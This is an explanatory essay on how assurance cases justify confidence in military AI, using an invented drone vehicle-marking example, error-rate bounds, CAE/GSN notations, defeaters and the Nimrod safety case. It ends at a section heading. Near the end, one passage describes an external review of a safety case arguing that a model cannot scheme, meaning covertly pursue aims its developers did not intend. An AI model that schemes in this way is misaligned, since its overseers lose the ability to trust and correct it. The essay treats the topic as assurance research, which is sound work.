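# Transparency of Justification in the Assurance of Military AI

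## What it means for a justification to be visible

Assurance means giving the people responsible justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use. Engineers have done this for decades with aircraft and offshore oil platforms. Armed forces now need it for artificial intelligence (AI), especially machine learning, in which developers train software on examples instead of writing out its rules. Nobody can fully predict how such software will behave in conditions the examples did not cover, so the people who buy, approve or rely on it depend on a justification. A justification consists of a claim that the software is good enough for a task, evidence for that claim, and reasons why the evidence supports it. Transparency of justification means that a given audience can see and question the claim, the evidence and the reasons.

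Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, make the property one of three guiding principles in a proposal for the US Department of Defense. Testers, operators and high-level decision-makers, they write, must be able to see what justifies the claims about a system and which data or analyses stand behind them. (Their other principles are that no system is free of risk, so the question is always which risks are unacceptable, and that oversight has to continue after fielding.)

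An invented example will help explain the terms. An army wants software that marks each vehicle it classes as military in video from a surveillance drone. An analyst will then confirm or reject each mark. Testers ran the software, without an analyst, on daylight footage of open desert showing 1,000 military and 1,000 civilian vehicles. It marked 920 of the military vehicles and 30 of the civilian ones.

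### Claims, evidence and argument

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard that ISO, IEC and IEEE issue jointly. Its final draft, from July 2025, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. The finished edition came out that December.

In the draft, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a precisely defined property. It limits the property's values and the uncertainty about them, for a stated period and under stated conditions. For example, a claim could state that in daylight, over open desert, the version under test marks at least 90 of every 100 military vehicles and at most 5 of every 100 civilian ones. Daylight and open desert are part of the operating conditions, which are the environment, tasks and users for which someone makes the claim. "The software finds military vehicles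 reliably" is not a claim in this sense because it doesn't define "reliably" or state any conditions.

Evidence is the data the argument refers to, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations and audits. In the example, the evidence is the outcome for each of the 2,000 vehicles. A reader could look up those outcomes in the evidence file, which is the collection of footage, labels, test records and analyses.

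The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here, it might start from the fact that the software marked 92 per cent of the military vehicles. With a sample of 1,000, chance alone would shift that figure by about 1.7 percentage points in either direction, so the true rate is very probably above 90 per cent, provided that the test vehicles are a fair sample of the vehicles the drone will meet. Almost any error in the argument would come from that assumption rather than from the arithmetic.

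An assurance case sets out claims, evidence and argument in writing, either in prose or in one of several diagram notations. Sources differ on how strong the argument must be. ISO/IEC/IEEE ask for a sound argument, one whose premises are all true and guarantee the conclusion. This is hard to attain because no tester can establish in advance that next year's footage will resemble this year's. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) ask for something more attainable, an argument that gives reasons for belief but that later facts could still overturn. Engineers call such a fact, or a doubt about one, a defeater. In the example, snow on the ground or a new paint scheme on the enemy's trucks could be a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, makes "indefeasibility" the criterion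 of justified belief, which means roughly that no remaining doubt would change the conclusion.

People who build a case therefore have to look for defeaters. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, tells developers to try to make the system misbehave, and adds that a team that finds no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough.

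The gap between test and use can be wide. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) describes how the US Patriot missile defence system was tested before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The tests included a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Coalition aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had not appeared in the tests. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Razin and Alexander give several contributing causes, including training that had taught crews to trust the system. But before the war, a sceptical reader with the test record and a forecast of the air traffic could have asked why anyone thought the tests supported conclusions about how the system would perform in that traffic.

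Justified confidence is confidence no stronger than the available evidence and reasoning support. It comes in degrees, and so does the need for it. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, the more people depend on a system, the stronger the grounds for confidence they should demand. Dstl ties the need to risk and exposure, so a handful of systems used for a short time may need less assurance than thousands used for years. Kapusta and colleagues write of "sufficient" confidence, and count a system as assured once the relevant stakeholders have that confidence and have accepted the case. The choice of word matters somewhat because "sufficient" describes what a decision needs rather than what the evidence supports, and a commander in a hurry may find very little confidence sufficient.

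The phrase "justified confidence" came into US defence policy through *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body. A footnote credits the wording to the 2019 edition of the international standard. The commission's recommendations did not bind the Pentagon, but the vocabulary spread. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarises a September 2022 workshop on the Army's use of AI in command and control. The commission wanted justified confidence because, it warned, AI systems that routinely fail or behave unpredictably will lose the support of everyone they depend on, from military leaders and operators to Congress and the public. But this is a reason to want confidence of any kind, since people also adopt, fund and support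 systems in which their confidence is misplaced, at least until something goes wrong.

### Trustworthy systems and assured systems

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, keeps apart what the commission's warning runs together. He wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and the views are his own. On his definition a system is trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

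1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does well what it is for.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids undesirable behaviour.
3. The people who are meant to work with it will dependably employ it correctly.

A purely technical test leaves out the condition about people. In one of Tate's civilian examples, a self-driving car that occasionally needs its bored driver to take over at once cannot be trustworthy, however well it drives, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours without taking part. In another, software for reading medical images helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinics it raised costs without improving detection rates, and in some cases patients did worse. The usual explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. In the drone example, the 920 correct marks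 and 30 wrong ones are relevant to the first two conditions, but they do not show whether a tired analyst will reject a wrong mark at the end of a shift.

A system can meet all three conditions without anyone having good grounds to think so. Tate compares this with early civil engineering, when builders often found it easier to build a bridge than to work out how much weight it could carry. He therefore calls a system *assured* only when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. Applying this definition requires specifying whose confidence is needed, how much they need given the risks and benefits, and how much the evidence justifies in that context.

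A claim that a system is assured must therefore state for whom and for what use. An army might have sufficient grounds to let the vehicle-marking software decide where to point a second camera, since a wrong mark wastes a few minutes of flying time. The same error rate, 30 wrong marks per 1,000 civilian vehicles, might rule out using the software to identify targets, even with an analyst checking.

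The authority may not need to see the evidence in person. A general who has never opened a test record can have justified confidence if competent, independent testers have read it and reported honestly. But the general then needs grounds for relying on the testers, so it must also be visible who checked, whether they had a stake in the outcome, and what they could not test. Without this information, the general's confidence could match the evidence only by luck.

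### Explanations, source code and test records

Explainability and access to source code are also often called transparency. Explainability is the ability to give an understandable account of why a system produced a particular output. Access to source code means that an outsider can read the program and, in machine learning, its parameters, which are the numbers the software has learned from training examples. Either may contribute to a justification but is not one by itself.

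Porter and colleagues make much the same distinction. They use "machine transparency" to mean visibility of what goes on inside a system, including explanations, and "assurance transparency" to mean visibility of the human decisions around it, such as why the developers chose one dataset over another. They concede that the two overlap. If developers alter the training data, the altered data belong to machine transparency and the reasons for the change belong to assurance transparency. Transparency of justification is closer to assurance transparency, and emphasizes whether the decisions and the test results support the claim.

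Razin and Alexander report that testers rarely get the code and model parameters, and that some systems can't be explained even with that access. An inspector would learn little about how often the drone software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier by reading its parameters, but a good deal by running it on footage of buses. Access can still be useful, for instance when testers need to install instruments inside a system to measure how it behaves.

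Two variants of the invented example show how much these things can differ. In the first, the software explains its marks, but nobody has tested it. Next to each mark it displays the features that led to the classification, such as caterpillar tracks, a turret or a gun barrel. The analyst can use these to reject some bad marks, for example when the "barrel" is obviously a drainpipe on a builder's lorry. But there is no evidence for the claim that the software finds 90 of every 100 military vehicles. The explanations cannot provide it, because they come only with marks, and the vehicles the software misses have no marks.

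The analyst may still feel well informed. Razin and Alexander cite research in which users formed a general impression of whether to trust the system instead of weighing each explanation critically, and in which the mere appearance of openness was enough to raise trust. Kapusta and colleagues, however, regard explainability as a possible control on some risks and as a help in diagnosing failures. If testers collected the explanations for several hundred marks and found that the software was often responding to tyre tracks in the sand, they would have an excellent defeater for any use outside the desert, though collecting and comparing explanations in this way is a form of testing.

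In the other variant, the software produces no explanations and the vendor keeps the code secret, but the army holds the full record of the 2,000-vehicle test and lets its reviewers inspect every clip, label and result. That record supports the claim about daylight and open desert, because reviewers can count how many tanks the software recognised without knowing how it recognises them.

Statisticians have made this kind of reasoning quite exact. At the National Academies workshop, Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania described conformal prediction, a method for giving reliable error rates for a model whose workings nobody can inspect. The user chooses a score for how badly a candidate label fits the model's prediction, computes it for the correct labels on a set of examples kept back from training, and finds the threshold below which, say, 95 per cent of those scores fall. For a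 new image, the method lists every label that scores under the threshold, so it might give "tank or tracked digger" instead of just "tank". These lists will contain the true label 95 per cent of the time.

Roth also described two limits of the guarantee. It holds only on average, so a group that makes up less than 5 per cent of cases could have no coverage at all, and it assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the old. Both limits apply to the opaque software. Suppose the 1,000 civilian vehicles in the test included 30 ambulances, and those were the 30 vehicles the software marked wrongly. The overall error rate would still be 3 per cent. Only a reader who could open the evidence file and sort the results by vehicle type would discover that the software classed every ambulance as military.

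Opacity also weakens any argument that the software will work in conditions that were not tested. Dstl, writing about computing hardware whose designs a buyer cannot inspect, notes that black-box testing gives confidence mainly in the specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware tested, and that each change calls for more testing. An engineer who understood what the software responds to could at least make an educated guess about how it would perform in snow. For the stated claim, though, the opaque, tested software is far better supported than the explainable, untested software, because people can examine the test evidence.

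### One window or several audiences

Tate thinks the word "transparency" is misleading because it suggests that there is one truth about a system, which everyone will see if the view is clear enough. Tate argues that no form of trust is the same for all observers, and that someone has to establish and assemble the facts differently for each of them. An explanation that helps an operator rely on a system appropriately is generally not the one that satisfies a regulator.

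The vehicle-marking figures support his point. The tester correctly reports that the software wrongly marks 3 per cent of civilian vehicles. If the drone watches a road on which 1,000 vehicles pass and only 20 are military, then at the rates from the test the software will mark about 18 of the military vehicles and about 29 of the 980 civilian ones, so about six marks in ten will be wrong. The analyst could see the tester's figure clearly and still not know what share of the marks are wrong, which is what the analyst needs and which depends on the traffic as well as on the software.

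Tate proposes replacing the metaphor with a finite list. Each entry names the stakeholders, the claim they need to believe, the argument for it, the evidence the argument requires and the level of confidence that is enough. In an entry for the example, the stakeholder might be the commander who will approve the software for daylight surveillance of open desert. The claim would be that the software marks at least 90 of every 100 military vehicles, the argument that the test footage is typical of the area, the evidence the results of the 2,000-vehicle test, and the required confidence 95 per cent. Such a list is less elegant than "the system must be transparent", but a test team can carry it out and a critic can point to a missing entry.

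The objection applies to "transparency" as a quality of the system alone, but not to the property defined at the outset, which already refers to a given audience. A list like Tate's is a good way to spell that property out. His alternative does carry a risk, because if each audience gets its own argument, somebody may start choosing arguments for their effect. Tate mentions that when American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That may well have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators. He also counts explanations as useful when they "increase stakeholder confidence in assurance claims", but as Razin and Alexander point out, openness about a system that performs poorly ought to lower trust in it. The safeguard is presumably to draw every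 version of the case from the same evidence file, so that an auditor can trace the commander's summary and the public statement back to the same 2,000 results.

Porter and colleagues reach a related position from ethics. Their template for an ethics assurance case, PRAISE, rests on the principles of justice, benefit to those affected, avoidance of unjustified harm, and respect for human autonomy. Transparency plays a supporting role and in their view matters only when, and because, it enables people to act on these four principles. They note that people may not understand the information they are shown, since readers differ in what they already know. They also think that transparency can do harm, because a developer can hide bad intentions by disclosing too much information, and because openness can conflict with security, as it may well do for a military system. They hold that communication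 should be truthful, relevant, sufficient and clear, but admit that nobody has yet worked out how to establish the right amount of information.

If visibility is valuable for what people do with it, the analysis should start with what each audience has to decide. Tate distinguishes the commander, the operator, Congress and the public. Razin and Alexander add the testers, and Kapusta and colleagues also expect international scrutiny. For the invented example, the list of audiences and their decisions might look like this.

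| Audience | What it must decide | What it would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Whether the evidence supports the claim, and what is still untested | Footage, label and result for every one of the 2,000 vehicles |
| The analyst | Whether to accept this mark, on this road, today | When the software tends to fail, and how many marks to expect to be wrong |
| Senior decision-makers | Whether to approve the software, for which uses and within which limits | The claim, the remaining risks, and the gaps: no snow, no night footage, no analyst in the test |
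| The legislature | Whether to pay for it, and whether officials are supervising it properly | Who checked the case independently, and what they found |
| The public | Whether to accept this use of AI on its behalf | The stated use, its limits, and what happens after a wrong mark |
| Other states | Whether to believe assurances about how the army will use it | Whatever the army can show without helping an enemy to defeat the software |

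Display transparency, which concerns what the analyst sees on the screen, is a separate subject and mostly relates to the moment of use rather than the approval. Of the groups in the table, testers, analysts and senior decision-makers work inside the defence organisation, where the obstacles to openness are mostly contracts, habit and lack of time. Secrecy is the main obstacle for the legislature, the public and other states, which are partly or wholly outside the organisation.

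The drivers of the civilian vehicles are missing from the table because nobody asks them to decide anything, but they would still count under the PRAISE standard. Porter and colleagues hold that using a system is ethically acceptable only if no affected stakeholder could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. Their example is a city's robo-taxis. The standard is harder to apply to war, where the crew of an enemy tank has every reason to object to being found, but it applies more easily to a family in a car. The family would suffer the consequences of a wrong mark, will never read the evidence file, and depends on other people to have asked what happened to the ambulances.

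## How a claim is tied to its evidence

A reader should be able to find out from the assurance case whether anyone asked about the ambulances. How easy that is depends on how the writers structured the case. In the invented drone example, the software wrongly marked 30 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles as military. The army thought this was too many, so the developer retrained the software. Testers then ran the new version on 1,000 civilian vehicles that had not appeared in training or in the first test, and it marked 12 of them (1.2 per cent) as military. The army now wants to claim that the software will wrongly mark at most 2 per cent of civilian vehicles when in use.

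### From the top claim down

*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes a six-step method for building an assurance case. The team states a claim and the basis for it, chooses a line of argument and states the basis for that, works the argument out in detail, and then attaches the evidence. This order is sensible because a team that starts from the test results it already has will be tempted to write a claim to fit them.

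The top claim in the example is that over open desert, in daylight, version 2 of the software marks at most 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as military. The claim should specify whether a pickup truck with a gun mount but no gun counts as civilian, and whether the software "marks" a vehicle if it does so in one frame of video out of several hundred, or only if the mark stays on the screen. It should also specify the camera, the altitude and the area, because all of these can change the percentage.

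The top claim follows, with some allowance for chance, if four narrower claims (subclaims) are true:

1. Version 2 wrongly marked 12 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles in the test.
2. The 1,000 vehicles are a random sample of the civilian vehicles that the drone will meet.
3. The testers knew which vehicles were civilian and counted the marks correctly.
4. The army will field the same software that the testers ran.

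Each subclaim needs its own evidence. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) mentions test results, a description of how the testers selected the tests, and version records showing that they ran the right software. In a real case, it adds, the testing alone will require dozens of such items. Part of subclaim 2 is a prediction, which the writers will have to label as an assumption, a claim they accept without evidence. A doubt about any of the four, such as a rumour that half the footage came from one car park, is a potential defeater.

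Subclaim 1 is about the test, and the top claim is about use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call these claims about "something measured" and "something useful". They illustrate the difference with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But the statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes with heavy engine damage had mostly not returned, and advised putting the armour where there were no holes. Drone testers could also rely on an unrepresentative sample. If the army's archive keeps only footage that somebody found clear enough to save, then 1.2 per cent is the error rate only for clear footage.

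### Twelve wrong marks in a thousand

Software with a true error rate well above 1.2 per cent could get a lucky 12. To allow for this, statisticians look for the highest true rate at which a result this good would still occur 5 per cent of the time. If $p$ is the true rate and the vehicles are independent trials, the number of wrong marks follows a binomial distribution, and the upper bound is the value of $p$ that solves

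$$\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{1000}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{1000-k}=0.05$$

The solution is about 0.0194, or 1.9 per cent. As a check, software with a true rate of exactly 2 per cent would make 20 wrong marks on average in a test of this size, and 12 or fewer in just under 4 per cent of such tests. So the evidence only just supports the claim at the 95 per cent level. With 13 wrong marks, the bound would have been about 2.06 per cent.

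The "95 per cent" means that testers who use this method repeatedly will set the bound below the true rate at most 5 times in 100. It accounts only for chance in which vehicles appeared in the test. *Assurance 2.0* therefore puts this kind of uncertainty in one branch of an assurance case and doubts about the soundness of the test in another.

One such doubt is whether the testers reported everything. *Assurance 2.0* gives the similar example of a claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if its failures are ignored, so the claim has to be that the system passed them in succession and that there were no other failures. Suppose the developer in the drone example had tried ten different sets of 1,000 vehicles and reported only the best result. Software with a true error rate of 2 per cent would then produce a result of 12 or fewer about one time in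 three.

The calculation also assumes that the test's mix of vehicles and weather resembles the mix in use, and that the 1,000 trials are independent. The second assumption can easily fail with video. Suppose the 1,000 "vehicles" are 1,000 images, 20 frames each of 50 vehicles. Frames of the same lorry a fraction of a second apart are almost identical, so if the software gets one wrong, it will probably get the neighbouring frames wrong too. In the extreme case, where it gets all 20 frames of a vehicle right or all 20 wrong, the test contains only 50 independent trials.

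| What the testers had | Independent trials | Vehicles wrongly marked | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different vehicles | 1,000 | 12 | 1.9% |
| 50 vehicles, with all 12 wrong frames from one of them | 50 | 1 | 9.1% |
| 50 vehicles, with no wrong frames at all | 50 | 0 | 5.8% |

Fifty vehicles are too few to support a 2 per cent claim, even if the software makes no mistakes. That would take 149 different vehicles without an error. The result could also be worse than the table shows. If the 12 wrong frames came from 12 different vehicles, the software wrongly marked 24 per cent of the vehicles at some point, though whether that counts depends on the definition of "mark".

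The headline figure is 12 in 1,000 in all of these versions except the one without errors. A reader can tell them apart only if the evidence file identifies the vehicle in each image. A commander who sees only the percentage would have no reason to ask for this modest addition.

### What the notations record

Engineers often draw a case as a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The University of York developed GSN in the 1990s. The two notations mostly use different words for the same things.

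| Part of the case | CAE | GSN | What a reader can check in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the writers want to establish | Claim | Goal | Whether it names a rate, a version and conditions |
| How they get there | Argument | Strategy, with justifications | Whether "at most 2 per cent" follows from "12 of 1,000" |
| What it rests on | Evidence | Solution | Whether there is a result for each vehicle |
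| Scope and definitions | Part of a claim, or a side claim | Context | What counts as civilian, and as open desert |
| What they take as given | Side claim or assumption | Assumption | Whether anyone has looked into the sampling |

A side claim is a condition that must hold for a step in the argument to work. In the drone case, the side claim for the statistical step is that the vehicles are independent and come from the right population. If the diagram omits this claim, a reader can notice without knowing anything about neural networks.

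The notations differ somewhat in where they put the reasoning. In GSN, a strategy groups claims under a heading without asserting anything, so a reader who wants to know why the claims are enough has to look for a justification. In CAE, each argument step should come with a written explanation. Rushby thinks separate boxes for context and assumptions are unnecessary because ordinary subclaims can serve the same purpose. This view has some merit, since a subclaim visibly needs support, while an assumption in its own box can remain unsupported for years. However, labelled boxes let a reader find the assumptions quickly.

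*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a real system that uses AI. The team is building a simulation of British airspace in which to train and test AI air traffic controllers. Their top claim is that the simulation has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses", and six context boxes define the terms, including "sufficient" and "intended uses". According to these boxes, the simulation leaves out military aircraft, except where they affect civil traffic, and simplifies the crowded lower airspace around London. Keane and colleagues write that they do not yet claim to have assured the system. For now, the case shows a reviewer what evidence they still need, which a summary of results would not.

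### The 2025 framework for the Pentagon

The framework by Kapusta and colleagues applies the same ideas to US defence acquisition. They work at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. They prescribe no notation, but they set the same top claim for every system: used within its stated scope, it will do what it is meant to do and create no unacceptable risk at any stage of its life. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and harm includes damage to society and the mission as well as to people and property.

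The process has three phases. To *prepare for assurance*, the developers describe the need, the system and its foreseeable misuse. They record which parts use AI and on what data, and break the top claim into subclaims. They also decide what types of evidence they will need and how reviewers will accept or reject the case. To *establish assurance*, they plan an assessment, carry it out, analyse the results, fix what they find and check the fix, repeating this as needed. They then submit the case for review and acceptance. To *maintain assurance*, they monitor the system in the field and reassess it, since an argument about one version may no longer hold when the software or its surroundings change.

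The assurance plan coordinates this work, setting out activities, roles, schedules and resources. The process should also produce documentation of the system, a set of claims and the accepted cases. The plan may be the most valuable of these to a reader, because it should exist before the results do. If the army wrote down "at most 2 per cent, on 1,000 different vehicles" in advance, nobody could quietly change it to "at most 3 per cent" after a bad test. But Kapusta and colleagues expect developers to move back and forth between the phases and revise documents as they go, so a reader would need the earlier versions of the plan as well as the final one.

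The framework is also meant to bring separate reviews together. Safety engineers, cybersecurity teams and lawyers in the department each review a system by their own criteria and in their own vocabulary. Kapusta and colleagues imagine a security team that tests for familiar software vulnerabilities and a safety board that confirms a robot's mechanical reliability, while neither considers that an attacker could make the robot move dangerously by showing its camera a specially designed pattern. Because the framework has a single top claim, somebody has to argue that the separate reviews together support it. Developers can reuse the documents they already produce for those reviews, which should save some repeated testing.

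The framework is deliberately flexible. It sets no acceptable level of performance or risk, prescribes no methods for assessing either, and assigns no roles. Developers are to establish the criteria by which stakeholders express their confidence, and to get guidance from their own organisations. Templates and examples are left to future work. Two programmes could therefore follow every step and produce cases of very different quality. No step is specifically a search for defeaters, although the analysis of results includes looking for gaps and issues.

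### Doubts on the record

Rushby makes the search for defeaters central. He borrows an example from Bertrand Russell, in which Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and concludes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but only because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her reason is poor, and in an assurance case she would be at fault for not considering that the clock might be broken. Rushby's remedy is the test of indefeasibility, which in its strict form requires that no new information would change the conclusion. He adds a more realistic version, which requires only that the people who build the case cannot *imagine* any such information. This standard is weaker, and it is easier for a less imaginative team to meet.

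Rushby also wants every step of reasoning to be deductive, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. "The software wrongly marked 12 of 1,000 vehicles" supports the claim that the rate in use is at most 2 per cent, but doesn't guarantee it. When an argument falls short in this way, Rushby reasons, a premise must be missing. Writers should add the premise if they know it. If they don't, the argument has an unknown defeater. In the example, the missing premises are subclaims 2, 3 and 4, plus the allowance for chance. Adding them doesn't reduce the uncertainty, but it moves it into premises that can be checked against evidence.

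*Assurance 2.0*, which Rushby wrote with Robin Bloomfield, turns this into a working method, and in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* they give the details. Anyone with a doubt attaches it to the part of the case it concerns. Somebody investigates it, and there are three possible outcomes:

- **Refuted.** A reviewer suspects that the 1,000 images show only 50 vehicles. The evidence file lists 1,000 different vehicles, so the doubt was a false alarm. It stays on record with the answer, and the next reviewer who has the same worry can look it up.
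- **Sustained.** A reviewer suspects that the testers filmed nothing in dust, and is right. The army has to run more tests or exclude dust from the claim.
- **Accepted as a residual doubt.** The army knows about the doubt, has not removed it, and has decided that it can live with the risk.

Residual doubts come in four grades. A *significant* doubt is above the threshold of concern and must not remain. *Minor* doubts are tolerable individually but could add up, and they count as *manageable* if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold. *Negligible* doubts don't matter even in large numbers. A doubt that sounds negligible can be significant. For example, a tired tester might have overlooked one wrong mark, but a thirteenth wrong mark would take the bound above 2 per cent.

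To weigh a piece of evidence, *Assurance 2.0* recommends considering how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}$$

where $a$ is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $b$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent if the army's claim is true and just over 2 per cent if it is false. The probability of 12 or fewer wrong marks is then 0.79 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, which gives 0.90 out of a possible 1. Compare a certificate stating that the testers followed the approved procedure. They would probably have followed it either way, so the certificate scores close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby don't think people should usually calculate the number, but asking the question informally would remove a lot of paper from a lot of files.

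Bloomfield and Rushby are also wary of a single confidence figure for a whole case. They cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, which examined 12 proposals for calculating one and found that all of them could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby's own method is to multiply the confidence in each subclaim. If the army is 95 per cent confident in each of the four subclaims, its confidence in the top claim is about 81 per cent. But deleting a subclaim raises the figure, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values mean little. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another approach, which is to report the number of resolved defeaters out of the number identified, such as 9 out of 10. A team could improve that score by raising trivial doubts and resolving them.

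Bloomfield and Rushby themselves doubt whether machine learning can pass the test of indefeasibility. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), they write that classical assurance depends on near-complete understanding of how a system works, which is infeasible for systems that learn from examples. They would rather trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that can catch its mistakes. This works less well for software that interprets images, because a component that checks what an image shows may also need machine learning.

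The evidence a claim needs depends on how rare and how serious the error is. A test on a thousand vehicles is enough to measure an error rate of 2 per cent. Airliners are allowed about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and demonstrating this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators accept airliners because engineers understand the software well enough to believe that it has few or no critical faults. The army can therefore rely mainly on test results for common errors, but for very rare and very serious ones it needs an argument about how the software works, which is the kind of argument that is hardest to give for machine learning.

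### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure of an assurance case involved a military aircraft, the RAF Nimrod XV230. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an inquiry for the British government, records that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

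Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reprints extracts in which he writes that it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Risktec notes in *The folly of ‘paper safety’* that earlier incidents should have alerted them.

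Thirty years without a failure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, without other information, a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of doing so again for the same length of time. The safety case was supposed to provide that other information.

The Nimrod safety case had much of what people ask for when they ask for transparency. It was written down and extensive, and an independent adviser had taken part. *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, a speech by Haddon-Cave published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, describes it as a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe when it manifestly was not. A reader can check every hazard listed in such a document and still learn nothing about the hazards that are missing. Rushby would require an explicit subclaim that the listed hazards are the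 only ones, with evidence of how the engineers searched for them and how diligently. This would at least have directed readers to the weak spot, though engineers who already believed the aircraft was safe might have signed that subclaim too.

Haddon-Cave thought that if the writers of the Nimrod safety case had used proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss. He therefore didn't conclude, as critics can, that safety cases produce documents instead of safety. In his December 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. He is probably right, but attitude is hard to see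 for anyone who has to rely on the finished document. The best visible evidence of it may be a record of the doubts that people raised and what they did about them, although keeping that record can also become a tick-box exercise.

Rushby himself names confirmation bias as the main objection to assurance cases, since people whose job is to argue that a system is acceptable will look for evidence that it is. He proposes that several reviewers with different points of view examine the case vigorously. *Assurance 2.0* goes further and suggests that a separate team write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. The countercase team has the easier task, because one strong defeater is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a wholly independent team might raise objections that have little to do with the original case, and they present the countercase as an idea still to be evaluated.

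A harder objection to answer is that there is little evidence that assurance cases improve decisions. Civil aviation has long used DO-178C, a software guideline that works by checklist. For the most critical software it lists 71 objectives, and people independent of the developers must check 33 of them. It contains no explicit argument for why meeting these objectives makes the software safe. Yet as of 2017, Rushby knew of no aircraft accident or serious incident that investigators had traced to a flaw in software development, although some had involved flawed requirements. A method without assurance cases therefore has one of the best safety records in software. Rushby replies that nobody understands very well why the checklist works, so nobody knows how to adapt it to more autonomous aircraft, and that an explicit argument would help. That seems to me a good reason to expect assurance cases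 to help with AI, but it isn't evidence that they have.

### How well readers find flaws

Even a good case is useful only if its readers can find its flaws. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which explores having language models review cases written in GSN, lists several difficulties for human reviewers. They may have to dig the argument out of the surrounding documents, which safety engineers call industrial archaeology. The writers may have assumed that reviewers know as much about the system as its developers do. Reviewing also takes considerable expertise. Even someone with access to the whole case can sign it without understanding it. *Understanding* (2026), a follow-up to the work on Assurance 2.0, notes that the method still needs a way for people to show that they understand a case.

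Published safety cases give readers little practice in handling doubts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search of papers from 2004 to 2024 for safety arguments that included defeaters. The search often found partial cases with none. The final collection held six safety arguments from ten papers, including arguments the research team had developed for small drones. The defeaters fall into seven broad categories, which a reviewer could use as a checklist. But they are doubts that somebody noticed and wrote down, so they do not show how well readers find flaws. Measuring that would require planting known flaws in a case and counting those that reviewers catch.

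AI companies have begun to write safety cases for their own models, and outsiders have begun to review those cases. Google DeepMind wrote one for "scheming inability", the claim that a model is incapable of covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how a review team checked the case against the rules of CAE and then went through every element of the argument. Two reviewers each took one branch, listed the defeaters they found and criticised each other's work. The problems the team found included an incomplete top claim, inadequate definitions, missing side conditions and unresolved defeaters.

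A reader can find an undefined term or a missing condition in the text of the argument without access to the model. These findings do not show that the model can scheme. They also do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the case contained. A parliamentary committee's adviser could find such flaws in the drone case in the same way, if the army let the adviser read it.

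## The data and analyses that testers need to see

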